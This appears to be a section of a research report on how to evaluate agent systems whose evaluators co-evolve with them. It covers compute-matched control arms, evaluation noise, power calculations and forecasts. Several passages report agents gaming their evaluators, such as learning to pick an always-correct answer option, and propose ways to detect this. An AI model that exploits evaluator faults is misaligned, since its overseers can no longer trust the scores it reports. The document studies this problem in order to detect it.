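Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show why the extra-compute arm is necessary in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave each method a budget of five rounds or attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three models averaged 68.2% with one attempt and 72.3% when they chose the best of their own five attempts. Searching for a better harness without access to the benchmark's tests gave 67.4%. A second search that could use the tests for 45 tasks left the average score on 34 other tasks unchanged at 63.2%.

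Extra attempts aren't always the best use of a budget, though. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with repeated attempts and a fixed harness, and 77.5 when the same budget went to adapting the harness to each game.

The extra-compute arm must not use the final judge to pick its answers. When Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to choose among the five attempts, the average rose to 82.0%, but an agent doing real work would not have those tests. The arm should also be able to split its compute between longer reasoning and more attempts, because longer reasoning alone can stop helping. On the full DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.0% at low effort and 73.2% at both high and maximum effort.

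"The same compute" also needs a definition. Over its full DeepSWE run, the co-evolving search used 2.88 billion cost-weighted tokens and the fixed search used 2.53 billion. A search also happens only once, while extra attempts use tokens on every later task. Spread over a million later tasks, a search of 2.88 billion tokens adds 2,880 tokens to each, compared with 2.88 million if there are only a thousand. Researchers should report both the total tokens used and the tokens used per later task.

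The closest published precedent is an experiment on proofs by Iacob and colleagues. They compared their full system with a control in which the search could still edit both the prover and the grader, but a fixed grader scored the search. This separates the benefit of working on an evaluator from the benefit of using its verdicts, which the DeepSWE comparison could not do. The full system's prover averaged 3.60 out of 7 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), and the control's averaged 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). The difference favors co-evolution, but the experiment was far too small to settle the question.

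### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result on held-out measures | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Co-evolution beats the other three arms, and its advantage grows with compute | The ceiling lifts |
| Co-evolution leads early, but the other arms catch up | Ordinary scaling, with the same ceiling reached sooner |
| Extra compute does as well as co-evolution | Ordinary scaling |
| The scheduled and co-evolving arms tie, and both beat the other two | Changing evaluators helps, but they needn't respond to the agent |
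| Scores from the agent's own evaluator rise while held-out scores stall or fall | The loop stalls or drifts |

The fourth result would mostly support the deflationary view, since developers already replace their tests from time to time. Co-evolution might still produce the replacements using fewer resources.

Gaps in percentage points can mislead because they shrink as both methods approach 100%. A better measure is the compute multiplier, how many times more compute the rival needs to reach the same score. In the earlier invented sigmoid example, the run with an earlier midpoint always needs half as much compute as the original, so its multiplier stays at 2. The run with a higher ceiling has a multiplier of 3 at a score of 35%, 12 at 47.3% and about 100 at 49.7%. A constant multiplier therefore points to greater efficiency, and one that grows with the score points to a higher ceiling.

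### What to measure

The experiment should cover one kind of work with exact answers, such as bug fixing, and one without, such as research reports. For bug fixing, the held-out score can come from hidden tests that no arm used during the search. For reports, it can come from a panel of models from families not used in the search. Researchers should also record the score each agent gets from its own evaluator. If that score rises by 15 points while the held-out score rises by 2, the evaluator has probably drifted or the agent has learned to exploit it.

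Human experts should compare reports in pairs without knowing which arm each report came from. If experts truly prefer the co-evolved report 60% of the time, a study needs about 194 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. At two hours per comparison, the study would take nearly 400 hours of expert time, which is expensive but possible.

Testing agents against evaluators from other generations can show whether the agents are cycling. If researchers replace the evaluator ten times and save one agent from each period, they can test eleven agents against eleven evaluators, for 121 pairings. If later agents do better only under later evaluators, they may just be adapting to a changing standard.

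A test of transfer needs tasks from different software projects, and preferably some of a different kind. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) provides a model. It tests agents on unseen tasks after one round of optimization, then optimizes them again and checks whether the earlier gains survive. Only one of the three optimizers it compared improved performance on the unseen tasks after the first round.

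To test for the ceiling, researchers should fit their curves and publish the predictions before the final stretch of training, so that they can't choose the curve after seeing the result. Suppose that after 16 units of compute, the sigmoid predicts a score of 66% at 64 units, give or take 2 points, while a formula with no ceiling predicts 72%. A final score of 67% would support the ceiling, and 72% would count against it. A fall to 60% would count against both formulas, as R-Zero's decline did. The test is demanding because the curves must predict scores two doublings of compute ahead.

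### The Resolution Hypothesis

All these comparisons depend on telling real improvements from noise, which seems to be harder than most studies assume. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, argue that agent-code search and similar methods often stall because their evaluations can't identify improvements, even when the model proposes good ones. They use "resolution" to mean the smallest true improvement that an evaluator can reliably detect.

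The study tested seven methods with six models, using 1,030 searches and more than 10 million model calls. In one experiment, a model wrote 100 "skills" (written instructions for an agent). For each task, the best skill was on average 3.4 points better than luck alone would explain, so there were real improvements to find. But in a similar pool, trying two skills once each identified the better one only 49.7% of the time. Language-model judges that read the whole attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

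These mistakes can make a search appear to work. For two of the methods, validation scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search. When Zeng and colleagues retested the same agents up to eight times per task, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points.

The same noise affects published comparisons. In nine papers on these methods, the new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points, and none of the 171 results included an error estimate. On Terminal-Bench, comparing four methods with one search each would identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

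Many of the gains large enough to detect came from faults in the evaluation. In one mathematics benchmark, 85 questions included the option "a stronger result can be proven", and it was always correct, so an agent could score higher by learning to choose it. After Zeng and colleagues repaired faults like this, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A few gains remained, including 5 to 8 points on a question-answering benchmark where the agent had learned to find better sources.

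Running a fixed evaluator more often can also make it more useful. Averaging 16 trials per candidate instead of using one raised the mean final score from 61.4% to 64.4%. The fixed arm should therefore be able to use its compute for repeated trials, because otherwise co-evolution could score higher simply by collecting more evidence.

The study covers agents with frozen weights, so its findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. Its skill-selection experiments used only Terminal-Bench tasks and one model, and programs with exact, repeatable scores may be much easier to compare. The study also doesn't test co-evolution, because none of its seven methods replaces its evaluator. The Red Queen search gathers more evidence than a single trial provides before relying on a candidate. Still, the study is a strong reason to distrust small differences between single searches.

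### How many tasks

Suppose one agent's true success rate is 82% and another's is 75%, roughly the scores in the DeepSWE comparison. If each agent attempts a separate set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.82 and *p*₂ = 0.75, the formula gives about 540 tasks per arm. Power would be only about 10% with 28 tasks and about 25% with all 113 DeepSWE tasks.

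Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because easy tasks that both solve and hard tasks that both fail say nothing about which agent is better. Only the tasks on which they differ matter:

| Tasks on which the agents differ | Only the first solves | Only the second solves | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (as if unrelated) | 20.5% | 13.5% | 540 |
| 17% | 12% | 5% | 265 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 150 |

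*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that runs McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, and corrects for making several comparisons at once. With a simple correction, comparing the co-evolving arm with each of the other three would require about a third more tasks.

The tasks also have to be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true standard error was three times the usual estimate, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Bugs from the same software project may be related in the same way, so 500 bugs from ten projects would be much weaker evidence than 500 bugs from 500 projects.

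Running each task several times can partly make up for having few tasks. In an example where task difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that averaging four attempts per task halves the variance of a score, and that no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so extra attempts are often worth running.

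### Why more tasks aren't enough

Testing two agents on more tasks compares them more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another search with the same method would find an equally good agent. Ye and colleagues found that adding a self-improvement loop increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, with the best and worst of three runs up to 10 points apart.

Zeng and colleagues estimated how much the true quality of the agents a method finds varies from one search to the next. The standard deviation ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark. If it is 4 points, the results of two searches with the same method would differ by 7 points or more about 22% of the time, even with unlimited test tasks.

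To detect a 7-point difference with 80% power, the standard error of the difference must be about 2.5 points, a variance of about 6.3. Ten searches per arm contribute 2 × 4²/10, or 3.2. If the agents differ on 17% of tasks, testing them on 540 shared tasks contributes another 3.1. Ten searches per arm and about 540 shared tasks is therefore a reasonable plan, with somewhat more of each to allow for several comparisons.

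Smaller differences take much more testing to detect. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3.4-point margin on Terminal-Bench requires 23 searches per method, or about three if researchers test each resulting agent many times.

### Proposed forecasts

The forecasts below are this report's own, and their probabilities are rough judgments. An "adequate study" means one with all four arms, equal compute, at least ten searches per arm and at least 500 shared held-out tasks (or 200 blind expert comparisons for work without exact answers). The middle four forecasts apply only if such a study exists by the deadline. Otherwise, they count neither for nor against co-evolution.

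| Deadline | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Someone publishes an adequate study | 35% |
| End of 2027 | Co-evolution beats the fixed evaluator by at least 5 points on software tasks | 45% |
| End of 2027 | Co-evolution beats both the scheduled and extra-compute arms by at least 3 points on software tasks | 20% |
| End of 2028 | Experts prefer co-evolved reports to the extra-compute arm's at least 60% of the time | 30% |
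| End of 2028 | The compute multiplier over the best rival arm at least doubles between the first and tenth evaluator replacements | 10% |
| End of 2028 | A leading company publishes a controlled test of co-evolution on a flagship model | 10% |

For the middle four forecasts, the 95% interval should also exclude no advantage or, for the multiplier, no growth. The second forecast has the highest probability because ECHO and EvoRubrics already beat fixed evaluators by similar margins, although neither ran enough searches. Beating all the rival arms is much less likely, since most of the co-evolved DeepSWE agent's lead over the unmodified model disappeared when both used high reasoning effort. The forecast for reports is higher than the forecast for beating both rivals on software because good fixed evaluators are scarcer for reports.

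Each view also needs a result that would count against it.

If the fixed or extra-compute arm caught up with the co-evolving arm once every arm's compute was quadrupled, that would be evidence against co-evolution raising the ceiling. Fitted ceilings within 2 points of each other would also be evidence against it, if the final stretch of training confirmed them.

It would be strong evidence against the pessimistic view if the multiplier doubled over ten replacements while the evaluator agreed with human experts as often at the end as at the start. The experts would have to provide new labels for this test, because an evaluator might have adapted to the old ones.

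The result hardest to explain under the deflationary view would be the co-evolving arm leading both the scheduled and extra-compute arms by at least 3 points at every budget, with a confirmed ceiling at least 5 points higher. A lead over the fixed arm alone would be consistent with that view.

### Who could run the tests

Outsiders could run much of this experiment on agent code. The robot searches cost about $24 to $27 each in model calls, so a pilot with forty of them would cost around $1,000. Forty searches the size of the full DeepSWE run would use about 115 billion cost-weighted tokens. At list prices, that would cost roughly $58,000 with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra or $575,000 with GPT-5.5, excluding the final tests. The cheaper model would make repeated searches affordable, but the results might not hold for stronger models.

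University groups could also run the four arms on small models whose weights they can train. Forty runs like the 8B EvoRubrics experiment, at about 480 GPU-hours each, would take about 19,200 GPU-hours, not counting the judge's compute. If researchers release the outcome of every task and every search instead of only the averages, outsiders could also check published results for related tasks and for searches that did well by chance.

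Only a leading laboratory can test whether co-evolution matters for its largest training runs. It would have to train copies of the same saved model with and without evaluator updates, keeping everything else the same. It would also need to vary the amount of reinforcement learning, because the gain attributed to each change can depend on the order in which developers made the changes.

Several full-size runs may be too expensive even for a large company. A practical alternative would be to train many smaller models and publish predictions for one or two large ones. To check the results, outside researchers would need saved agents and evaluators from several points in training, along with records of compute and of human changes to the tests. The company could give them this access without releasing the weights publicly.
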